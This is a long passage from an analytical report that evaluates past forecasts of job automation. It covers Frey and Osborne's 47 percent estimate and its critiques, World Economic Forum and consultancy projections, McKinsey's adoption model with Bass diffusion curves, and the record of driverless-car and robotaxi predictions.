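Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, examined each stage of the method and found the labels to be its weakest part. They could not see how anyone who had read the task list for accountants and auditors could call the whole job automatable, because the list includes interviewing staff, advising management and designing the systems that automate bookkeeping.

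They also objected to the phrase "conditional on the availability of big data". Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1 were non-routine desk jobs, such as surveyors, credit analysts and market researchers, and O\*NET gives 12 of those 13 an average or above-average rating for "getting information". Gathering the data is a large part of these jobs, but the labellers had to assume that someone had already done it.

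In Frey and Osborne's own averages, manual dexterity rises from 22 in low-risk occupations to 34 in medium-risk and 36 in high-risk ones. It should fall if dexterity is a bottleneck that protects jobs from automation. Coelli and Borland found much the same with two other statistical models, so they blame the labels rather than the classifier.

A label records a judgment about whether a machine can do a job. Anyone can check that judgment later, so a wrong label is an input error. Assuming that the required data exist is a model error, because it removes part of the work from the job before the rating starts.

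The cut-off also belongs to the model, and the result depends heavily on it. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share for employees at different cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Share of jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

Frey and Osborne give no reason for choosing 0.7 as the threshold for high risk. They also took the shape of the distribution, with most occupations near 0 or 1, as evidence that automation would come in two waves separated by a "technological plateau". Coelli and Borland think the shape is much more likely a by-product of the method, because the formula for the probabilities pushes them towards 0 and 1, and the labellers had split the 70 occupations almost evenly between automatable and not automatable.

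### From 47 percent to 9

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, then used Frey and Osborne's scores to estimate the risk for individual jobs instead of whole occupations, because two people with the same job title often do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, but only 24 percent of these clerks do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, whose probability is 92 percent, only 4 percent do.

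Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, in which workers in many countries report what they do at work. The US data gave only broad occupational groups, so each worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. Arntz's team entered each worker several times, once with each possible score, and estimated how the scores vary with tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the entries closest to the estimate, estimated again, and repeated this until the weights stabilised. Only 9 percent of US workers had a predicted probability of automation of 70 percent or more.

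Opinions about technology did not change between the two studies, so the fivefold fall comes entirely from the model. Arntz and colleagues attribute all of it to differences between workers with the same job title. Coelli and Borland doubt this, arguing that the survey's 39 broad groups and limited list of tasks blur the differences between occupations, which pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

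Suppose 50 workers have a risk score of 0.95 and another 50 have a score of 0.05. If their reported tasks explain only part of the difference, the predicted scores might be 0.65 and 0.35. The average is still 0.5, but the share above 0.7 has dropped from 50 percent to zero. This probably explains some of the fall from 47 to 9 percent, because Arntz and colleagues report that their scores moved away from both extremes.

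Two years later, in the OECD paper *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini again used the judgements of Frey and Osborne's experts to score individual jobs, but with finer occupational categories and bottleneck variables closer to the original ones. Quintini's conference slides of the same name (2019) list the Canadian part of the survey as the source of the finer categories. Nedelkoska and Quintini found 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries at high risk, using the same 70 percent threshold, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018).

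The two studies' average estimates of the share of jobs at risk are 9 and 14 percent, but their estimates for some countries differ much more. Arntz and colleagues put Norway one point above the US and Slovakia almost two points above it, or about 10 and 11 percent. Nedelkoska and Quintini put Norway at 6.5 percent and Slovakia at 34.6 percent. Both teams used the same survey and the same experts' opinions, yet the second estimate for Slovakia is about three times the first.

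Later work for the OECD moved further from rating occupations as a whole. For *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), AI experts rated how easily each of about 100 skills and abilities could be automated. Even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

Frey and Osborne reject this whole line of estimates. In their later *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, they argue that counting the tasks a machine can do would lead to the conclusion that lamplighters' work could not be automated. Engineers automated it without building a robot to carry a ladder from one gas lamp to the next. They put in electric lights, which at first had a switch on each lamp, and later controlled them all from substations. The same goes for lift operators and switchboard operators.

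The 9 percent estimate also rests on a model assumption, because scoring today's tasks holds the design of the work fixed. Redesign has ended whole occupations, such as lamplighting, which is a good reason not to treat 9 percent as the truth. But lamplighting doesn't support the 47 percent estimate either, because it doesn't show how often whole jobs disappear. Even typists did not disappear in the BLS projections, though their number fell.

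### What happened to employment

Coelli and Borland also tested whether occupations with higher scores had grown more slowly than the rest. For 701 occupations, they compared the change in US employment from 2013 to 2018 with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, giving large occupations more weight. They did not test whether 47 percent of jobs had gone, which would have been unfair after five years.

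Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent, against 10.9 percent in the others, a gap small enough to have arisen by chance. The full range of automation probabilities predicted growth better than the high-risk category did. An occupation with a probability of 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of 0, a gap unlikely to arise by chance, but the probabilities explained only about 2 percent of the variation in growth.

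Since 2003 economists have sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. When the regression included this older and simpler classification, Frey and Osborne's scores added little explanatory power.

| Also in the regression | Growth gap between probability 1 and 0 | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6.6 points | 0.006 |
| Routine/non-routine and manual/cognitive categories | −2.7 points | 0.35 |
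| An index of how routine the work is | −1.6 points | 0.70 |

Routine cognitive jobs, mostly in offices and sales, grew by about 1 percent, and the other three categories by 11 or 12 percent. Frey and Osborne had put 81 percent of routine cognitive employment at high risk, so they correctly identified the weakest category, but a classification ten years older had also identified it. Their most visible error was outside the office, where personal care aides, whom they had put at high risk, grew in number from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

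The bottleneck theory may have been better than the labels. Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing little dexterity and perception grew about 6 points less than those in the middle, which the theory implies but the labels do not. However, occupations needing the most dexterity and perception did not grow faster than the middle group, so the findings only partly support the theory.

The OECD checked its own 14 percent estimate in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6 percent on average in the riskier half of occupations and by 18 percent in the other half. The OECD is too generous in calling its estimates good predictors on this evidence, because it did not check whether a simple routine/non-routine split would have done as well, and Coelli and Borland had shown why this matters. Food preparation assistants, the group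 with the highest risk, grew faster than every other group except computing professionals. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth, and they may have had faster productivity growth, which would fit the idea that automation lowers prices and so creates work elsewhere.

The most readily quoted comparison comes from *Oops*, by the US technology think tank ITIF, and covers 2013 to the end of 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation ITIF lists as most at risk, grew by 16.4 percent, while employment of recreational therapists, the least at risk, fell by 8.9 percent. Across all occupations, ITIF reports that higher risk went with weaker employment, but the correlation was only 0.26.

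Two occupations prove little, because any list of 702 will contain a few bad predictions at each end. The error on underwriters is still informative, because they were among the 70 occupations that the labellers scored by hand. Those were the cases the labellers felt surest about, and the classifier did not cause the error. ITIF also misdescribes the estimate it is testing, writing that 47 percent of jobs "would likely be eliminated" where Frey and Osborne wrote "at risk". The US changed its occupational codes in 2018, in the middle of ITIF's period, and ITIF does not explain how it matched old codes to new ones, so some of its gaps may be measurement error.

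BLS had to solve the same problem when it checked its own projections for 2014–24. Its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes how it merged some occupations and split others by their earlier proportions. The results, in its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, are the best available guide to what a good ten-year forecast looks like. BLS expected occupations to grow by 6.5 percent on average, and they grew by 12.9 percent. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic, which its projections leave out by design. Employment growth can exceed a careful projection by 6 percentage points, so the 16 million jobs the US added after 2013, which ITIF also cites, are weak evidence about automation.

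BLS again only narrowly beat the rule of unchanged shares in projecting the mix of occupations. The gaps between projected and actual shares added up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the rule. Each misplaced job counts twice in these sums, so BLS's advantage was about three quarters of a percentage point, almost exactly what Stekler and Thomas found for 1988–2000.

The unchanged-shares rule can also test Frey and Osborne's forecast, because its error for a group is the amount by which that group's share of jobs changed. They expected the first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics, the bulk of office and administrative support, and workers in production. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of jobs changed by 2.1 percentage points in office and administrative support, 0.8 in production, and 0.2 in transport and material moving. BLS doesn't give the direction of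 these changes, but even if transport's share fell, a drop of 0.2 points in a growing workforce is far from the replacement of most of its workers.

### Was it a forecast at all?

The usual defence is that none of this matters because the 47 percent measured what machines could do, not what employers would do with them. Frey and Osborne's text supports this. They wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they acknowledged leaving out future wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and the possibility that automating some tasks frees workers for others. In this report's terms, the 47 percent is therefore an exposure figure, with an unusually strict all-or-nothing rating.

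Other passages are forecasts. In their introduction, they say they will argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". They describe high-probability occupations as "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and they present the figure as a guide to how many new jobs the economy would need to replace those at risk. In *Generative AI can potentially disrupt labour markets*, their own university's Oxford Martin School also treats the estimate as a forecast, writing that the two "predicted that almost half of jobs were at risk".

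Reading the 47 percent as technical potential excuses the missing economics, but it leaves the labels open to challenge. Employment statistics cannot refute a figure that is only about capability, but one can still ask whether the capability existed. The labellers were asked about state-of-the-art equipment, which in 2013 could not interview an accountant's clients or drive a taxi unaided through an ordinary city.

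Frey and Osborne set economic factors aside because they expected scarce labour to raise wages relative to the price of machines in the long run, eventually making automation profitable. On this view cost affects only the timing, but timing matters in a forecast for "a decade or two". Arntz and colleagues show how slow firms can be to adopt technology. In a 2015 survey, only 18 percent of German firms had heard of the government's programme for digital factories, and 4 percent had started such a project or were about to.

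Frey and Osborne deliberately left out demand. They distinguished a destruction effect, in which machines take over work, from a capitalisation effect, in which cheaper production leads firms to expand and hire, and considered only the first. Arntz and colleagues cite a study of 27 European countries that estimated both effects for 1999 to 2010 and found that computers had created a net 11.6 million jobs. Leaving out cost and demand is a model error in anything offered as a forecast of jobs, and the 2013 model had no variable for inputs such as the price of a robot.

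### After generative AI

Frey and Osborne reviewed their estimate in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2024). They now describe the 47 percent as the share of jobs "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics, which is milder than "at risk" and closer to what they had measured. They count their prediction about fashion models as a success, since companies now generate digital models in large numbers. ITIF had cited that prediction as one of the study's obvious mistakes.

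Frey and Osborne concede that two of the three bottlenecks to automation have weakened. Language models can now handle many social exchanges that take place on a screen, and as a general rule, they write, AI can potentially automate tasks that people can do remotely. Generative AI can also do creative work that recombines existing ideas. They think that face-to-face relationships, truly original work and physical tasks in unpredictable places will stay with people for the foreseeable future. Their expectation that language models were near the limit of their abilities now looks wrong, because models have improved enormously since GPT-4.

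In 2013, Frey and Osborne rated journalists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk, though they also wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". They predicted that automation would mainly affect low-wage, low-skill jobs. In their later reappraisal, white-collar workers are the ones under pressure.

Frey and Osborne have also changed their view of what happens to an exposed job. They compare generative AI to the satellite navigation that let drivers without local knowledge work for Uber. Frey and two co-authors had found that when Uber entered a city, taxi drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 percent but the number of drivers did not fall. Frey and Osborne expect AI to do something similar in writing and design, where novices gain most and experienced people face more competition. They also now allow for demand, since cheaper copy-editing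 might mean cheaper books and more jobs elsewhere in publishing. The 2013 model did not include these effects, and correcting its inputs would not have added them.

Researchers could in principle rerun the model with realised inputs by relabelling the 70 occupations according to what machines can do today and training the classifier again. Some labels would move down if the labellers took interviews with accountants seriously. But machines overcame the creative and social bottlenecks sooner than Frey and Osborne assumed, and correcting that alone would raise the risk estimates for journalists and art directors and push the total above 47 percent. So it's quite possible that better inputs would raise the model's headline figure.

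The employment checks to 2018 and 2021 are a fairer test than they might seem, because they end before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the bottlenecks were still roughly where Frey and Osborne had put them. The high-risk occupations still grew, and the scores added no predictive power to a classification from 2003. As with the BLS projections for packers and cashiers, the checks can't show how much of the miss came from input error and how much from model error without a record of which firms bought the machines.

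Counting from publication, the forecast's "decade or two" ends in 2023 or 2033, so it has failed at the early date and is not yet due at the later one. If AI removes a great many jobs by 2033, but they are the jobs of programmers, writers and analysts rather than lorry drivers and cooks, the total may come near 47 percent even though the model picked the wrong occupations. Which occupations shrink will therefore be a better test of the model than the total.

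## Consultancy projections made between 2013 and 2020

Frey and Osborne left out cost and adoption. Consultancies and business organisations that published forecasts in the same period accounted for these by either building costs and delays into a calculation or asking large employers about their plans and scaling up the answers. Most of these forecasts gave a target year, and several of those years have now passed.

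### Trillions of dollars by 2025

In May 2013, McKinsey's *Disruptive technologies* (Manyika, Chui and colleagues) estimated that twelve selected technologies could together be worth $14 trillion to $33 trillion a year by 2025. The automation of knowledge work, meaning software that handles loosely worded requests and makes judgements that used to need a trained person, made up $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion of this. The report equated that gain with the output of 110 to 140 million full-time workers. That is $47,000 to $48,000 per worker at both ends of the range, so the estimate amounts to a quantity of labour multiplied by a price.

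McKinsey's 2013 dollar range includes *consumer surplus*, the benefit that buyers get beyond what they pay, which GDP leaves out. Statistical offices also don't measure how many workers' worth of output software supplies. The closest figure is a 2025 estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans got $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. That is about a fiftieth of the low end of McKinsey's range, but it covers only one country and one kind of software, and it leaves out gains to firms. McKinsey's projection was very probably too high, though nobody can say by how much.

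McKinsey's original estimate described a potential impact, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but two McKinsey articles presented it as one. The researchers wrote that the technologies "could" have this impact and called their estimate "neither predictive nor comprehensive". Four months later, *The disruptive dozen* (2013), a short article on the same findings, stated that the combined impact "will reach" $14 trillion to $33 trillion by 2025. In an article on the McKinsey website, the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, also wrote that the automation of knowledge work "will generate" more than $5 trillion in 2025.

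The date the technology became available is one input that can be checked. Software that could handle loosely worded requests across most office work reached the general public only at the end of 2022, which left firms three years to buy it and reorganise around it. Its late arrival therefore probably explains part of the error in the projections.

### Employers' plans, multiplied up

The World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, based its projections on surveys. For *The Future of Jobs* (2016), it asked 371 large companies, employing more than 13 million people in total, how they expected their staffing to change by 2020, then scaled up the answers to 15 economies with about 1.9 billion workers. It repeated the exercise in 2018 and 2020 with different companies and more countries.

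| Report | Target year | Jobs lost | Jobs gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |

The Forum hedged all three projections. In 2016 it wrote that current trends "could" lead to the net loss, and in the later reports it wrote that jobs "may" disappear and new roles "may" emerge.

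In the 2018 report, the surveyed companies expected to cut 0.98 million jobs and add 1.74 million. The Forum applied these plans to the staff of large firms across 20 economies, which made both headline figures about 76 times larger. In 2020, the scaling seems to have turned a net loss into a net gain. Surveyed employers expected redundant roles to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their staff, a fall of 6.4 points, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent, a rise of 5.7 points. Yet the headline figures showed a net gain of 12 million jobs, presumably because of the weights that the Forum gave to industries and countries.

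These totals can't be checked against what happened, because labour force surveys count jobs but don't record whether a job went because a machine took over the work. The International Labour Organization also estimated that the pandemic cut working hours in the target year 2020 by the equivalent of 255 million full-time jobs worldwide, which would hide a net loss of 5 million from any other cause. The swing between the first two reports, from a net loss of 5 million jobs in January 2016 to a net gain of 58 million in September 2018, is another reason for doubt. Machines did not change enough in that time to explain it, whereas the sample, the countries and the scaling all changed.

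The Forum's surveys also contain a forecast that can be compared with its outcome, though it gets much less attention. In each round, employers estimated the share of work done by machines at the time and the share machines would do a few years later.

| Survey | Machines' share at the time | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% by 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% by 2027 |

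In 2018, employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected machines' share of work to rise by 13 percentage points in four years. The Forum's 2023 survey, begun in late 2022, found a rise of 5 points. The Forum acknowledged in its 2023 report that the pace of automation had contradicted employers' 2020 expectations.

The 2025 outcome is harder to judge because the Forum had by then added a category for work that people and machines do together, and whether the forecast was met depends on how that work is counted. Employers reported that machines did 22 percent of tasks, people and machines together did 30 percent, and people alone did 47 percent. Counting half of the combined work as done by machines brings their share to 37 percent, 10 points below the forecast, while counting all of it brings the share to 52 percent, above the forecast.

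Companies also bought particular technologies less often than they had planned. In the 2018 survey, 73 percent of companies said they were likely to adopt machine learning by 2022. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 30 percent of EU firms with at least 250 employees used any form of AI in 2023. The Forum's companies were mostly multinationals, far larger than Eurostat's typical large firm, so some of this gap is measurement error. But the Forum's series, which compares employers with employers, also shows adoption falling short of plans.

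The Forum's estimate of machines' share of the work in 2022 was too high, but there is no way to work out how much that inflated its job totals. The Forum took both figures from the same questionnaire instead of calculating jobs from machines' share, so there is no model to rerun with the true share.

### Gartner, Forrester and Boston Consulting Group

In 2014 Peter Sondergaard, then head of research at the technology consultancy Gartner, told a conference that by 2025 one in three jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines". If "converted" meant eliminated, the forecast was badly wrong, since the share of people aged 25 to 54 in the US who had a job rose from about 77 percent in 2014 to about 80 percent in 2025. It could also have meant that software would do much of the work in a third of jobs, which would make it a forecast of adoption with no agreed way to measure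 it. Sondergaard gave a single number with no inputs, so nobody can tell which part of the reasoning was wrong.

In December 2017, Gartner made a more modest forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million. Like the Forum's totals, these figures are counts of jobs by what created or eliminated them, and no official source counts jobs that way.

In 2016, Forrester, another technology research company, forecast that intelligent software would eliminate 6 percent of US jobs by 2021, starting with customer service representatives. BLS counted slightly more customer service representatives in 2021 than in 2016. Forrester also forecast in 2016 that automation would replace 16 percent of US jobs by 2025 and create new jobs equal to 9 percent, a net loss of 7 percent.

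The second forecast compares the economy with an imagined one that has no new automation, so the growth in US jobs from about 144 million in 2016 to more than 158 million in 2025 does not refute it by itself. But a net loss anywhere near 7 percent is hard to believe. It would mean that without the new automation the US would have had about 170 million jobs in 2025, or 12 million more than it did. Only between 7 and 8 million Americans were unemployed that year, so employers would have had to fill the remaining jobs with people who weren't looking for work.

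The best of these forecasts was for the number of installed robots, which the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counts. *The Robotics Revolution* (2015), by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), projected that the number would grow by around 10 percent a year over the next decade. The federation counted about 1.6 million industrial robots in operation worldwide in 2015 and about 4.7 million in 2024, which is growth of 12 percent a year, slightly more than BCG projected. BCG was less accurate about how much growth would accelerate. It thought the stock had been growing by only 2 to 3 percent a year, but by the federation's count it had already grown about 10 percent in 2014.

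BCG also expected robots' share of manufacturing tasks to rise from 10 to 25 percent by 2025. The federation counts robots, not tasks, so there is no measured outcome to compare with this forecast.

### McKinsey's model of 2017

McKinsey's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) was the period's most elaborate attempt to project employment from what technology could do. It covered 46 countries and about 800 occupations up to 2030. *Robots, Automation, and Employment* (Wolters, 2020), a review for a task force on work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reconstructs McKinsey's four-stage method.

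1. *Technical potential.* The researchers split the occupations into about 2,000 activities and rated each on 18 capabilities, such as understanding language or fine motor skill, with four levels for each. An algorithm trained on experts' ratings did most of the sorting. From interviews and past progress, the researchers then estimated when machines would reach each level. An activity becomes automatable only when machines have every capability it needs.
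2. *Building the product.* A working capability is not yet something a firm can buy. The researchers took the delay from the development times of 100 earlier automation products, measured from first research to launch.
3. *Cost against wages.* Firms start to buy when the product costs less than the worker. The initial cost was somewhere between 0 and 70 percent of the highest hourly wage that any of the countries paid for the activity. It then fell by 16 percent a year for hardware and 5.3 percent for software.
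4. *Diffusion.* Once the product pays, adoption follows a diffusion curve. The researchers took its shape from earlier technologies, including airbags, dishwashers, colour televisions, online flight booking and stents (the small tubes that hold arteries open). On average, half of the potential users adopt within 5 to 16 years.

McKinsey's 2017 report "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" estimated that automation could take over between almost zero and 30 percent of the world's working hours by 2030, equivalent to 10 million to 800 million jobs, with a midpoint of about 400 million.

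That range comes entirely from the inputs, as the last two stages show. Suppose a software product goes on sale in 2020 at 70 percent of the world's highest wage for the activity. Firms in the country with that wage save money by adopting it immediately. In a country where the wage remains at 20 percent of the highest, the cost has to fall from 70 to 20, which takes 23 years at 5.3 percent a year. If half of the potential users then take another 16 years to adopt, the country reaches 50 percent adoption in 2059. With an initial cost near zero and the faster diffusion, it reaches 50 percent in 2025. By 2030, adoption there is well past half in the fast case, while in the slow case no firm has a reason to buy yet. Uncertainty about when the capability arrives and how long the product takes to build widens the range further.

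Every scenario, from 10 million to 800 million jobs, uses the same modelling rules, so the range leaves out uncertainty about the model and does not measure total uncertainty. Wolters points out that McKinsey's researchers converted hours into jobs in strict proportion, so automating 10 percent of an occupation's hours removes 10 percent of its jobs (the factor of 1.0 in the accounts clerks example). They also held the mix of occupations, and of tasks within each occupation, constant to 2030.

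The studies of industrial robots that Wolters reviews give little support to a fixed factor. Graetz and Michaels found that robots raised productivity across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 without changing total hours worked. Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot in Germany reduced manufacturing employment by two jobs, but that gains in services offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a net loss of 3.3 jobs per robot in the US, even after allowing for gains elsewhere in the economy. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish manufacturers that bought robots increased employment by about 10 percent, while competitors without robots cut jobs. These results are for factory robots, and office software may have different effects. But the factor varies in size and sign from country to country, so a model that fixes it at 1.0 everywhere has a model error even if its inputs are correct.

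McKinsey's researchers presented 800 million as a gross figure for job losses. In the same report, they estimated that rising incomes, ageing populations and investment could create demand for 555 to 890 million additional jobs by 2030. The press mostly ignored this second estimate. Wolters, for example, quotes a headline in *Fortune* that robots "may steal as many as 800 million jobs".

Wolters criticises McKinsey's researchers for being vague, even in their technical appendix, about how the algorithm matched activities to capabilities. Other forecasts also used the ratings. According to Wolters, the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, combined McKinsey's automation potentials with local employment data to conclude in 2019 that 36 million American jobs, a quarter of the total, faced high exposure. Any error in McKinsey's ratings therefore also affects the Brookings figure, so agreement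 between the two is not independent evidence for either.

### Why early adoption can't fix the ceiling

McKinsey's researchers used the *Bass model* for the last stage, after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, who published it in 1969. It gives the share of all potential users who have adopted after *t* years as

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

The parameter *p* is the rate at which people adopt on their own initiative, and *q* measures how strongly they copy others. In any year, the rate at which the remaining holdouts adopt is p + qF, so adoption speeds up as F grows and slows when few holdouts are left. Multiplying F by the ceiling *m*, the share of all firms that will ever adopt, gives actual adoption:

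A(t) = m × F(t)

Early adoption data show how fast adoption begins but contain very little information about where it will stop. A writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, is therefore too hopeful in suggesting that managers could measure *p* and *q* from these data and then estimate the eventual market size.

One hypothetical technology has p = 0.02, q = 0.40 and a ceiling of 30 percent of firms. A second has p = 0.007, q = 0.343 and a ceiling of 90 percent.

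| Years since launch | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 35.2% |
| 15 | 28.9% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 29.9% | 86.1% |

The curves match to one decimal place for four years and differ by 0.2 points after five. A survey with a one-point margin of error would not show a difference between them until the seventh year. By then the first technology is already growing at its peak rate, which the second won't reach until its eleventh year. A forecaster in year 5 could fit either curve almost perfectly, but choosing the wrong one would make the long-run forecast wrong by a factor of three.

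Practitioners have known about this problem for decades. In a 1990 review, Bass, Vijay Mahajan and Eitan Muller warned that by the time there are enough data to estimate the parameters reliably, it is too late to use the estimates for forecasting. Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that ceilings fitted to short series tend to be only slightly above the latest recorded adoption, and rise as new data arrive. An analyst who fits the curve too early will therefore tend to conclude that the market is nearly full.

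McKinsey's researchers avoided the fitting problem by using the adoption curves of past products, including airbags, dishwashers and colour televisions, all of which caught on. Products that never caught on leave no long adoption curve, so a sample of successes will make diffusion look more certain than it is. *The disruptive dozen* describes a failure that such a sample would leave out. In the late 1990s companies formed more than 1,500 online exchanges for trade between businesses, expecting them to be the main commercial use of the internet, but most soon vanished. The curve's shape and ceiling are part of the model, so choosing the wrong precedents is a model error.

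### Earlier dates in 2023

In January 2017, McKinsey's researchers estimated that half of the world's work activities could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), Chui, Hazan and colleagues moved the midpoint to 2045 and the range to 2030–2060. They also raised the share of working time that existing technology could in principle automate from about half to between 60 and 70 percent. In a companion report on the US, including generative AI raised McKinsey's midpoint estimate for the share of work hours automated by 2030 from 21.5 to 29.5 percent.

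The stages of the model stayed the same, and the main change was to an input. The researchers had earlier given 2027 as the first year machines might match the median person at understanding natural language, and they now put that year at 2023. Language understanding matters because activities that take up about a quarter of all working time require it. A four-year change in one capability's date can't by itself move the midpoint by ten years, so other inputs must have changed too.

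Within the same few years, forecasters made input errors in opposite directions. Employers in the Forum's surveys overestimated how much work machines would do by 2022, while McKinsey's researchers expected machines to take longer to understand language than they did. Assuming an earlier capability date corrects only the second error, and it makes the 2030 figure less accurate if firms adopt as slowly as they did between 2018 and 2022.

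McKinsey's other long-range adoption forecast, by Bughin and Seong (2018), simulated the spread of five types of AI and found that on average 70 percent of companies may have adopted at least one by 2030, with fewer than half fully absorbing all five. They considered this pace relatively fast, at the high end of what earlier technologies had achieved. In McKinsey's own 2025 survey, 88 percent of respondents worked at organisations that used AI in at least one part of the business. Eurostat found that about 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI that year. The forecast has either already been exceeded or is far from being met, depending on whether one counts the large organisations that answer McKinsey's surveys or all but the smallest firms.

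McKinsey has consistently defended its work as describing scenarios. That is fair for the 2013 estimate, and for the 2017 one, where the researchers labelled the two ends of the range as the slowest and fastest adoption. But the 2017 range runs from almost zero to 30 percent of hours automated by 2030, so only a figure above 30 percent could prove it wrong, and a result inside it will be no evidence that the model works. The midpoint of about 15 percent and the higher US midpoint from 2023 are specific enough to test, but testing them will require a count of the hours that machines have taken over since 2016, which no statistical office keeps.

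## Forecasts for drivers and radiologists since 2015

Forecasts about one occupation are easier to check than forecasts about the world's working hours, because statisticians count drivers and radiologists, and regulators count at least some of the machines that were supposed to replace them. Two forecasts became famous in 2016. Carmakers and ride companies promised that cars would soon drive themselves, and many people concluded that driving jobs would disappear. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that software would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Ten years later, the US has more truck drivers and more radiologists than it had then, but for different reasons.

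### Driverless by 2021

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin 2016) reported that ride services would get it first and private buyers later. Ford's press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), called it a "high-volume" vehicle at *level 4*, meaning it would drive itself without human help, but only in the places and conditions it was designed for. A level 5 car would have no such limits. BMW and two partners planned an autonomous car with a steering wheel for the same year.

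Lyft co-founder John Zimmer went further in *Lyft Co-Founder*, predicting that autonomous cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. He wrote that owning a car costs the average American $9,000 a year, so most city-dwellers would give theirs up once autonomous rides were cheaper.

Arbib and Seba (2017) built a model on that argument for their think tank, RethinkX, in *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*. They forecast that fleets of autonomous electric cars would provide 95 percent of US passenger miles within ten years of regulatory approval, which they expected in 2021. They called this outcome "inevitable".

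The International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) cites two more cautious forecasts. In 2015, the consultancy KPMG expected 4 percent of new passenger vehicles to have level 4 or 5 technology in 2025, rising to 25 percent in 2030. Frisoni and colleagues did not expect fully independent driverless operation before about 2035.

| Forecast | Due | Record |
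|---|---|---|
| Ford: high-volume driverless car for ride services | 2021 | None. Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022 |
| Lyft: most rides autonomous | 2021 | Almost none. Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Lyft: private car ownership all but over in major US cities | 2025 | Most households in nearly every major city still own a car |
| KPMG: 4% of new passenger vehicles at level 4 or 5 | 2025 | No carmaker sold the public a level 4 car |
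| RethinkX: 95% of US passenger miles | 2030 | Not yet due. About 0.02% of driving in California in mid-2026 |
| Frisoni and colleagues: no independent driverless operation before this date | About 2035 | Driverless cars carried the public from 2020, and driverless trucks carried freight from 2025 |

Ford forecast only when a product would exist, so its miss is an input error for anyone who relied on the forecast. The Lyft and RethinkX forecasts also include a rule for what people do once the product exists, and robotaxis have been running long enough to test that rule.

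### Robotaxis arrived, but not at 16 cents a mile

Alphabet's Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October 2026 Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

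The best usage figures come from California, where the regulator collects them. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. From July to September, passengers travelled about 17 million miles in Waymo's cars, or about 0.02 percent of the roughly 80 billion miles Californians drive in a quarter.

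Arbib and Seba were not far off on when robotaxi service would start. They forecast 2021, and Phoenix had a public service in 2020. They also wrote that cost would override every other consideration, and that people would switch "wherever and whenever" the service was available. Phoenix is now six years into the decade they forecast, and it has at most a few hundred more than 500 robotaxis for about five million people. The usual explanation, that the technology came late, can't account for such a small fleet.

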